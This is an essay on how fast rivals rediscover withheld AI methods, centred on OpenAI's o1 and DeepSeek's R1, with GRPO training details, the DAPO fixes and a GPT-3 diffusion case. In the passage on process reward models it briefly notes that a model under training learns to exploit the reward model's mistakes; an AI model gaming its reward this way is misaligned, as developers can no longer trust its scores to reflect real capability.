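The near-simultaneous discoveries in machine learning happened while researchers in the field published almost everything, so the groups involved could read the same recent papers. If the leading developers stop publishing, their rivals can no longer build on the same work, and the time between one group's discovery and another's may grow.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay on the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He wrote that companies had published their best techniques until recently, so everyone used similar methods and newcomers could easily compete. Because the key ideas were becoming proprietary, he expected companies' methods to diverge and open-source projects to have much more trouble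 keeping up.

The effect could be large because methods build on one another. Suppose a new method depends on two earlier ones, and a capable rival needs four months on average to find each of the three. If the first developer has published the two earlier methods, the rival needs four months on average to find the last one. If the developer has withheld all three, the rival needs twelve. Withholding all three therefore cuts the rival's average rediscovery rate r for the new method from three a year to one a year, even though its researchers are just as good.

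Physicists withheld results in a similar way before the first nuclear reactor was built. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. The next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite himself, probably used an impure sample, and concluded that it absorbed too many. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce. An American paper with the correct figure might have exposed the mistake. Historians disagree about how much difference withholding it made, since another German physicist recognised that impurities were the problem and officials thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

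Ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb and urged him to start a Soviet programme. A company that suddenly stops publishing on one topic may likewise show its rivals where to look.

The main reply is that other AI developers still publish their methods. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1, DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique that needs less compute, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It later used GRPO to train R1, and anyone else building a reasoning model could use it too. DeepSeek and Moonshot also published their attention methods. In the example above, if one such developer publishes one of the two earlier methods, the rival's average time falls from twelve months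 to eight. If it publishes both, the leader gains nothing from having withheld them.

However, open developers can make up for a withheld paper only if they already know the technique. Releasing a model's weights is also a poor substitute for a paper, because the weights reveal only part of how the model was made. And a company that publishes to attract staff or customers may stop once it has a lead of its own to protect.

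Secrecy can slow the leader too. If five companies each find different useful tricks and none publishes, each has to repeat the other four's work or do without it. The leader gains time over its rivals only if secrecy slows them more than it slows the leader. This is most likely when the leader makes most of the discoveries and least likely when several companies are about equally good.

### What insiders say the secrets are worth

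Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic progress roughly tripled the efficiency of computing each year, with further gains from better ways of using the models. He expected American companies to be years ahead of Chinese ones in methods by default. If they could protect their secrets, he wrote, this lead could easily be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. But he thought that they were about to make the key discoveries for AGI and that China would obtain them because the companies' security was so poor.

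At a threefold gain each year, a tenfold advantage equals about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. The estimate therefore assumes that Chinese developers would find almost none of these improvements themselves in that time. If they found half of them (measured in orders of magnitude), the advantage would shrink to between threefold and tenfold. Aschenbrenner gave reasons to expect leaks but much less evidence about how slowly a rival would progress without them.

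Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that American companies would be years ahead if they had good security, which he said they lacked. DeepSeek released R1 about seven months after the essay appeared. The release counts against his prediction only if DeepSeek found the method without the help of leaks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that many algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that he wanted the US government to help defend against this.

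The figure is plausible for a large developer. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that the leading companies regularly find ways to make computing more efficient, with many gains of about 1.2 times, some of about 2 times and a few of about 10 times. A 1.2-fold gain would save a company $100 million on a $600 million training run, whether or not its rivals had the same method. The price therefore reflects the value of having the method, which may be much greater than the value of being the only company that has it. It also doesn't measure how long a rival would need to find the method.

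A collection of small secrets may preserve a lead for longer than any one of them would, because a rival that soon rediscovers most of them still lacks the rest. For example, thirteen separate 1.2-fold improvements multiply to about 10.7-fold. If a rival has an independent 70% chance of finding each one within a year, it will find about nine on average and has only a 1% chance of finding all thirteen. After the year, it will typically still be behind by a factor of about two. But the rival will probably also have found improvements that the leader lacks, and these could cancel the remaining gap.

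Aschenbrenner and Amodei both had an interest in saying that the secrets were valuable. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to models whose weights and recipes it keeps private, and he was arguing for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and for help with security. Both men also knew things outsiders don't, because they had worked at companies with such secrets. Liang, who said the opposite, had similar knowledge and an interest of his own.

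### What a developer can do with the time

In *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*, one commenter argued that a group that believes it has found a method leading to imminent AGI should have as long as possible to work out how to use it safely before dozens of other groups try it. The commenter therefore asked people not to help complete a leaked idea in public, and suggested waiting until somebody prominent had published the explanation. The commenter assumed this would happen sooner or later but still thought the delay worthwhile.

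The request had little chance of success, and the commenter soon regretted it after realising how many people were already trying to work out what Q* was. A developer can control what its own staff publish but can't stop outsiders from discussing a rumour. The safety argument also depends on how the developer uses the delay, since six more months do little for safety if the company spends all of them making the model more capable.

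A developer may also use the time to extend its lead. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), Gwern suggested that a model like o1 is valuable mainly for generating training data for the next model. When o1 solves a problem after many failed attempts, its developer can remove them and train the successor on the clean solution. A rival that rediscovers the method a year later still lacks the data the leader has produced in the meantime. The leader could even keep its best models private and release only smaller ones trained on their outputs.

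How far such a lead can grow depends on how long the process keeps producing improvements. Gwern expected progress to level off in many fields, because a developer can automatically check the answer to a sum but not whether a new theorem is interesting. If it does, a developer that starts later can still nearly catch up.

### The points in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Few people deny that rivals eventually find most important methods, or that a large company can gain something from a short delay. They disagree about facts, some of which outsiders can investigate:

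- How long before the public demonstration did the first developer have the method?
- How much did the rival learn from the demonstration, and had it already started work by then?
- Did the rival find the method itself, or did it rely on leaks, former employees or the first developer's model outputs?
- How much of the method lies in the idea, and how much in details and know-how?
- Does less publication by the leaders slow everyone else, or do open developers publish enough to make up for it?
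- How many methods have stayed secret for years?
- How large is the advantage while it lasts? A year alone with a method that saves 5% of the computation matters much less than three months alone with one that makes a new kind of model possible.

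## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's secret project to DeepSeek-R1

The gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models was ten weeks or more than a year, depending on the dates used. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, together with its recipe 130 days later. People who think withheld methods spread quickly usually cite this 130-day gap. But DeepSeek had shown a working reasoning model two months before R1, ten weeks after o1-preview. OpenAI had also started earlier than its release date suggests. It had been working on reasoning since 2021, and journalists reported a breakthrough in November 2023, more than a year before R1.

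### What researchers had already published

Most ingredients of a reasoning model were public before OpenAI released one. In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google showed that a language model does long addition more reliably if it learns to write the intermediate steps on a "scratchpad". Two months later Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, got a similar effect without additional training. Their method, chain-of-thought prompting, put eight worked examples before each question and raised the share of school word problems that Google's largest model solved from 18% to 57%. In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the examples weren't necessary. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised a GPT-3 model's score on one arithmetic test from 18% to 79%.

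Eric Zelikman and colleagues turned chains of thought into training data in March 2022. In their method, STaR, a model answers many questions with written reasoning, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. When the model fails a question, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. STaR is already close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

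OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023. Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions and used them to train a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. They compared it with an outcome reward model, which judges a solution as a whole. When each model picked the best of many candidate solutions, the process reward model chose a correct one 78% of the time and the outcome reward model 72%.

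In February 2024, DeepSeek's GRPO paper, *DeepSeekMath*, reported a modest gain in a small model's score on a test of competition problems, from 47% to 52%. That summer, two papers examined test-time compute. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that when a model attempted each of a set of real software bugs 250 times instead of once, the share it fixed at least once rose from 16% to 56%. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model sometimes solved without the extra compute.

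By August 2024, an outsider could read about writing out steps, learning from correct answers, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and spending more computation on each question. But nobody had publicly demonstrated that reinforcement learning could make a general language model write long chains of thought, correct itself, and keep improving with more training.

### OpenAI's work before the release

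OpenAI has not published a history of o1, but its researchers have described parts of it. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, a recorded OpenAI talk from October 2024, Giambattista Parascandolo says he joined the company in 2021 to work on reasoning, and he shows slides from that year. On one slide, GPT-3 gets a word problem about a shop that sells 29 7-kilogram bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon. GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, for the correct total of 322.

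If the slides are correctly dated, OpenAI knew about step-by-step prompting some months before Wei's and Kojima's groups published it, so this technique, too, was independently rediscovered. But the reasoning it produced was short and unreliable, and models had little text to learn better reasoning from, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Parascandolo says many people hoped reinforcement learning would let the model develop its own way of reasoning.

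The work took years. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown says that much of the research failed but OpenAI's leaders kept funding it. Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at the company on mathematics, had been less sure than Brown that it would work. He changed his mind when a model trained with the new method, plus "a bunch of fixes and changes", outscored all the specialised systems his team had built. In its chains of thought, the model wrote that it was stuck, then went back and tried another route.

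Brown remembers his own turning point coming at about the same time. The team had long discussed how to build in such backtracking. Then, as a baseline, they tried letting the model think for longer, and it began to backtrack without anyone having designed it to.

Neither researcher gives a date. Brown describes the discovery as coming after he joined OpenAI in mid-2023, so it happened in the fourteen months before the release. Press reports narrow the range a little. The first reports of Q* appeared on 22 November 2023. Reuters reported that the model could only do grade-school mathematics, but that its perfect scores on such tests had made researchers optimistic. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and that two people had seen demonstrations earlier that year in which it answered science and mathematics questions that no commercial model could answer.

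The link between Q* and o1 rests mainly on these reports. If the link is real, OpenAI had a promising result by November 2023 and a strong working system by mid-2024. The method that rivals had to rediscover may date from after the first reports, since a model that can do school arithmetic is far less capable than o1.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1-preview, described the method in a few sentences. A large-scale reinforcement-learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Two charts showed accuracy rising smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking. The horizontal axes showed computation on a logarithmic scale without numbers, so readers could not tell how much computation OpenAI had used.

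OpenAI's charts showed scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. The full o1, then unreleased, solved 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. o1-preview, the version available to customers, scored 45%.

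OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the reward design, the training data, the base model and the amount of computation. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. In the announcement, OpenAI gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage" and its wish to monitor chains of thought that it had not trained to look acceptable. When Sequoia's interviewers asked about the decision to hide them, Brown compared it to not sharing a model's weights.

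But the announcement included several complete chains of thought as examples. Anyone could read how o1-preview worked through a cipher, counted letters, tried one idea after another and abandoned those that failed. OpenAI also wrote that the model learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach. So rivals knew what successful reasoning looked like and roughly what kind of training had produced it.

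### How quickly others followed

The table counts the days to each follower from OpenAI's release and from the first press reports of Q*.

| Model and developer | Public date | Days since o1-preview | Days since first Q* reports | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k0-math (Moonshot AI) | 16 November 2024 | 65 | 360 | Test scores |
| R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 364 | Chat service with visible reasoning |
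| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 372 | Weights, no recipe |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 393 | Service, no recipe |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 425 | Weights and recipe |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 22 January 2025 (paper) | 132 | 427 | Recipe, no weights |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 460 | Service, no recipe |

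OpenAI was no longer the only company with a reasoning model by the time DeepSeek released R1, which is usually treated as the end of OpenAI's exclusivity because it came with a recipe. DeepSeek had already reported that R1-Lite-Preview scored 52.5% on AIME, above o1-preview's 45%. If that model used an early form of R1's method, DeepSeek had the method no later than 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and spent the remaining 61 days before R1's release on a stronger model and a paper.

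Counting from the Q* reports in November 2023 gives a much longer period, 364 days, before R1-Lite-Preview appeared. If OpenAI already had the essential method at the time of the reports, it had the method to itself for at least that long, and more than four-fifths of that time came before the release. If the method first worked in the demonstrations that Reuters described, the exclusive period was shorter, but still more than four months.

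Neither count measures how long DeepSeek spent on the work. It published GRPO 220 days before o1-preview, so it was already applying reinforcement learning to mathematics by the time of OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek may have been close to a reasoning model by then, or may have changed its plans completely after seeing o1-preview. The 69 days are compatible with both, and outsiders can't tell which happened without a record of DeepSeek's experiments.

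The dates are even weaker evidence for the American companies. Google and Anthropic had large research teams and strong base models, yet their first public reasoning models came later than DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. They may have found the method later, or they may have had it for some time and taken longer to test it and turn it into a product.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, without giving it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek used a fixed instruction to tell the model to write its reasoning before its answer, and a program rewarded the model for a correct answer and for keeping to this layout.

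GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns these rewards into changes to the model's weights. It repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. The model writes a group of G different answers to the same question.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

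The number calculated in the third step is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If the model writes four answers and only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a question the model usually fails than on an easy one.

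| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The model learns nothing when all four answers are right or all four are wrong, because no answer did better than the others. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, and which questions those are changes as the model improves.

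The size of each adjustment also needs a limit, because one lucky answer could otherwise change the model too much. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes 1.73 before the adjustment and 2.08 once it has become 20% more likely. Raising its probability further adds nothing, so this term stops pushing it up. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. D measures the drift, and β sets how much it counts.

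PPO, an older algorithm from OpenAI, usually trains a second network of about the same size to predict each answer's score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory and compute that the second network would need.

During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, or to 86.7% when it took the most common of 64 answers. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. It began to re-examine earlier steps and try alternatives, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing either. Lightman and Brown had described the same development at OpenAI, where backtracking appeared once the model could think for longer.

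R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 with a longer procedure. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then applied GRPO with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 correct pieces of reasoning from the resulting model and added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing. It then trained the base model on this collection and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, slightly behind o1's 75.7%.

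### Wrong turns

Outsiders who tried to reproduce o1 in the autumn of 2024 often looked for a more complicated method than this. In October Yiwei Qin and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *O1 Replication Journey*. They explored solutions as a branching tree, used a reward model to judge the steps, and combined failed branches and corrections into long training texts. Training on 327 such texts raised a model's score on competition problems by 8 percentage points more than training on ordinary solutions did. The model was still far from matching o1, and the group soon turned to distilling OpenAI's model. Alibaba's Marco-o1, released in November, also used tree search.

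Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publicly changed his mind about how o1 worked. A few days after its release, he wrote that it probably combined some kind of search with rewards for individual steps. By December he was arguing that talk of search had misled people, and that o1 could be an ordinary language model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. In November his own team had published *Tülu 3*, the paper that gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. The Tülu 3 model improved in mathematics but did not rival o1.

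DeepSeek tried both of the popular ideas early on and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three problems with process reward models. First, researchers can't easily define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect in bulk. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

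Tree search failed for other reasons. DeepSeek used AlphaGo's version, Monte Carlo tree search, with a value model to score partial solutions. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a Go player can move, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could spread, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also couldn't train the value model to score partial solutions well enough for the language model to keep improving. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the approaches can't work. Microsoft researchers had just used tree search and step-level scoring to bring a small model to 53% on AIME, in *rStar-Math* (January 2025).

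*Kimi k1.5*, from Moonshot (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), reported a score of 77.5% on AIME with a simple form of reinforcement learning that used no tree search, value functions or process reward models. Moonshot and DeepSeek published recipes with the same main simplification within two days of each other. Near-simultaneous papers have also appeared elsewhere in machine learning.

The published literature had probably contributed to the detour. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* had made the best-known case for process reward models, and Lightman, its lead author, then worked on o1. OpenAI has not said whether it used process reward models to train o1. The o1 announcement also made search a natural guess, because it included a chart of test-time compute and a score achieved with 1,000 attempts and a learned scoring function. Anyone who pursued that guess could lose months, even with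 access to the finished model.

### What changed once DeepSeek had published

The first small replications of R1-Zero appeared within days. On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley announced TinyZero, which applied the approach to a number puzzle called Countdown. A 3-billion-weight model learned to check and revise its attempts with less than $30 of computation. A day later, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems.

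These projects confirmed the idea on a small scale, but matching DeepSeek's results on a larger model was much harder. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers from the Chinese company ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek had applied its own reinforcement learning to this model and reported 47% on AIME. Yu's group got 30% with plain GRPO.

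*DeepSeek-R1*, as first published, included the GRPO formula but no values for ε or β, no training code and no dataset. Yu and colleagues wrote that others had also had trouble reproducing its results, and suggested that the paper might have omitted critical details. They then developed their own fixes and added them one at a time.

| Training method on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47% |
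| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + drop questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

Each fix deals with a problem that isn't visible in the formula. When an answer hits the length limit, the program marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound, so the model receives a misleading signal. Ignoring these answers raised the score by six points. The group later replaced the sudden penalty with one that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

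For their second fix, Yu and colleagues raised the clip's upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round of training, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. The model therefore reinforces likely tokens faster than unlikely ones, and its answers to a question become nearly identical.

Equal weighting of tokens corrects a flaw in the starting version of GRPO, which averages over each answer before averaging over the group, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. This weakens both what the model learns from good long reasoning and the penalties for rambling. Equal weighting added only one point but made training more stable. The biggest single gain, eight points, came from replacing questions whose answers all had an advantage of zero. These had been taking up more and more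 of each batch as the model improved.

The finished recipe reached 50% in half the training steps DeepSeek had used. The gain from each fix depends on the order in which the group added them, so it doesn't measure that fix's exact contribution. The result also doesn't show that DeepSeek used the same fixes without disclosing them. DeepSeek may have reached 47% with different data, other settings or more training.

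A later, longer version of DeepSeek's paper supplied some of the missing details. It lists the training questions by subject, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming. It also says that DeepSeek regularly replaced the reference copy in the drift penalty with a newer version of the model, because a long training run takes the model far from where it started. Yu and colleagues had faced the same problem and removed the penalty entirely. DeepSeek also found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when one setting was at its default of 0.95, but almost as well when it was 1.0. A team that had tried PPO with the default could easily have concluded that the whole approach was weak.

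*DAPO* appeared 56 days after R1's release and 186 days after o1-preview. A small experiment used the published idea within four days, but an open recipe that beat DeepSeek's result on the same base model took eight weeks. DeepSeek, though known for openness, had also withheld part of its method, and those eight weeks show roughly how long the missing details delayed a well-equipped group that already knew what to do.

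### Why nobody matched it sooner

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has reported, from a source he considers credible, that when OpenAI released o1, its employees believed other leading companies had already found similar methods. By this account, those companies were well behind, OpenAI had been holding the improvements for some time, and the release helped its rivals much more than it had expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until then, even though journalists had been writing about the project for months.

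The claim is second-hand and its source is anonymous, but it fits the dates. No other company showed a comparable model in the 295 days between the first Q* reports and o1-preview, and then four did within the next 98. If rivals had already had the method in September, at least one would probably have shown a comparable model sooner. If the claim is true, a developer can badly misjudge how exclusive its method is, and may give up a lead because it thinks the lead is already gone.

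By December 2024, Jesse Hoogland, another AI safety researcher, thought OpenAI had revealed enough to narrow the possibilities a great deal. Drawing on a talk by Alexander Rush and Daniel Ritter of Cornell, he listed four candidates. OpenAI could have trained the model on its successful attempts, rewarded individual steps, used a guide to steer a search, or joined several chains of thought into one. OpenAI's researchers had said backtracking emerged by itself, which counted against methods that build it in. Hoogland expected open developers to catch up, and thought DeepSeek and Alibaba might already have done so.

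He was right about the outcome, but narrowing the possibilities had not shown which one was correct. Rush considered some form of step-by-step reward the most likely, an idea DeepSeek had tried and dropped. OpenAI's scores offered better clues. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some writing tasks, as you would expect if the rewards came from automatic checks.

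The best evidence that R1's method resembles o1's comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In January 2025 he congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew OpenAI's recipe well enough to recognise the overlap, and he had little to gain from praising a competitor. But he said only "some", so the methods may differ in important ways. He also couldn't determine from the paper how DeepSeek had arrived at the ideas, and others at OpenAI were accusing DeepSeek of having trained on OpenAI models' outputs.

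Another explanation for the timing is that the idea could not have worked much earlier. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so if a base model never solves a hard problem correctly, or never checks its work, there is nothing to reward. On this view, people had the right idea in 2022 but had to wait for better models. Rivals succeeded at about the same time because their base models became good enough at about the same time, and OpenAI's secrecy had little effect on the timing.

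Several experiments support this. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning brought its 671-billion-weight model to 71.0% on AIME, but it brought the smaller Qwen2.5-32B to only 47.0%. When DeepSeek instead trained the smaller model on R1's reasoning, it reached 72.6%, so it could use good reasoning that it had not found by itself. In the TinyZero project, a model with half a billion weights guessed an answer and stopped, while models with 1.5 billion weights learned to search and check. Models of the same size can also respond differently to the same training. In March 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-weight models on the Countdown puzzle. Alibaba's Qwen improved greatly while Meta's Llama soon levelled off, but Llama caught up when the researchers showed it examples of checking and backtracking before the training.

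But weak base models can't explain the whole delay. Google and Anthropic had models in the same class as GPT-4 by the first half of 2024 but didn't show a reasoning model until months after OpenAI did. The evidence from academic groups is even clearer. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 a week after o1-preview, so researchers everywhere had a suitable base model for the next four months, which many spent on tree search and step-by-step rewards. The Berkeley and Hong Kong groups used the same family of models and announced their results within five days of DeepSeek publishing its recipe.

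## What rivals learn from seeing a result without the method

When OpenAI released o1, it did not disclose the method, but its rivals saw that a language model could learn to reason at length. If knowing this was possible is the main reason they followed so quickly, their success is weak evidence of how soon they would have found the method if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point on 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, the model from which it later built R1. He wrote on X that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", but extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will work. Many readers took this as a dig at DeepSeek. Altman had an interest in playing down what followers achieve, and OpenAI had itself built on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.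 His remark also doesn't distinguish followers who can copy a method from a paper from those who have seen only a result, and so know that something works but still have to find out what.

### What a demonstration gives away

Researchers whose experiments fail often can't tell whether they chose the wrong method or an impossible goal. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a goal is reachable, and that each serious attempt has a 30% chance of success if it is. After three failures, the team should put the chance that the goal is reachable at only 26%, and the chance that its next attempt works at 8%. If a rival then demonstrates the result, the team knows that the goal is reachable, so the chance that its next attempt works rises almost fourfold, back to 30%, even though the team has learned nothing about the rival's method.

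A demonstration also justifies spending. Suppose the search for a method costs $50 million and success would be worth $300 million. A company that puts the chance of success at 10% expects to lose $20 million. If a rival's demonstration raises that estimate to 40%, the company expects to gain $70 million. Researchers who could not get chips or colleagues for an idea can point to the rival's product and ask again.

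Finally, outsiders can rule out some methods by observing how long the finished system takes to answer, what it costs, and which tasks it does much better than earlier systems. If a team has eight plausible methods and tests them one at a time, at three months each, it will take 13.5 months on average to find the right one. Ruling out four cuts the average to 7.5 months. These clues can be misleading, though, as they were with o1, when many groups turned towards tree search because of them.

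Seeing a result without the method should most help rivals that could have done the work but had not decided to. Knowing that a goal is reachable does little for a group that lacks the chips or the engineers, and a group that was already sure of it and already working gains only clues about the method.

### GPT-3 and the one attempt at an estimate

Measuring the effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the first developer had stayed silent. Ben Cottier tried this for GPT-3 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies.

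OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. It described the design and training in a paper, kept the weights private, and later sold access to the model. The design was close to that of its predecessor, GPT-2, but OpenAI had made everything much larger, guided by the scaling laws it had published that January. These are formulas that predict how a model's errors shrink as its size, data and computation grow. In OpenAI's formula for computation, a tenfold increase lowers the measure of error by about 11%. The paper's main news was that following such formulas produced a model with surprising abilities, so knowing the result meant knowing most of the method.

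Cottier estimated that without the two papers, it would have taken six months for another developer to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it. His 90% interval was 1 to 18 months. He thought multiple discovery had played no significant part in the spread of such models. His best guess was that GPT-3's release had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling by six months, with the same 90% interval.

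Some of his evidence favoured multiple discovery. DeepMind was apparently developing predecessors of Gopher, its own very large language model, before OpenAI presented GPT-3. The scaling laws had been public for four months when GPT-3 was presented, just long enough for a well-prepared developer to spend two months preparing, one training and one evaluating. Some people at OpenAI also seem to have worried that others would build such a model first.

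The evidence on the other side was stronger. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" for DeepMind to scale up. Nobody announced a comparable model until the Korean company Naver presented HyperCLOVA a year later, which suggests that most such projects began after GPT-3. Cottier also compared GPT-3's training computation with the earlier trend and concluded that the model had arrived about 11 months early (90% interval 5 to 17 months). Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model, but that she didn't know whether it would have made one a priority.

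Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google had the engineers, data and chips they needed, and mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and that the gains from scaling were predictable. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest accelerating factor, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. This is good evidence that a demonstration works by justifying spending.

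Seeing the result helped poorer groups much less. The volunteer collective EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not managed it by 2022, largely because it lacked chips. Meta took 23 months to publish OPT-175B, the first successful explicit replication.

Cottier's estimates are fragile. His two six-month figures are a single guess, because he took the time to rediscovery from his guess about DeepMind and Google. He based that guess on the computing trend, the excitement after the release, and comments from three people. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication. If the publication saved it six months, it would otherwise have finished after thirteen. A rival might have met Cottier's test sooner than that, since Gopher was better than GPT-3 and rediscovering the scaling laws alone would also have counted, but six months seems unlikely.

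HyperCLOVA's date also shows that announcements are a poor guide to what companies have built. DeepMind had a better model by the end of 2020 but didn't announce it for a year. An outsider counting public models in mid-2021 would have missed it, and other companies may have had models they never announced.

Cost estimates don't show that followers save money by avoiding the pioneer's failures. Cottier put GPT-3's final training run at $12 million and all the project's computation, including trial and error, at $49 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, the figures were $1.7 million and $6 million. In both cases the total was about four times the final run, so Meta saved money through cheaper runs, using better chips and software, rather than by spending a smaller share on failed experiments. The estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, but they don't fit the tenfold saving that some Chinese researchers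 and investors have claimed for followers.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years they test their programs in a competition called CASP, on proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. On 30 November 2020 the organisers announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. The second-placed group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, was far behind.

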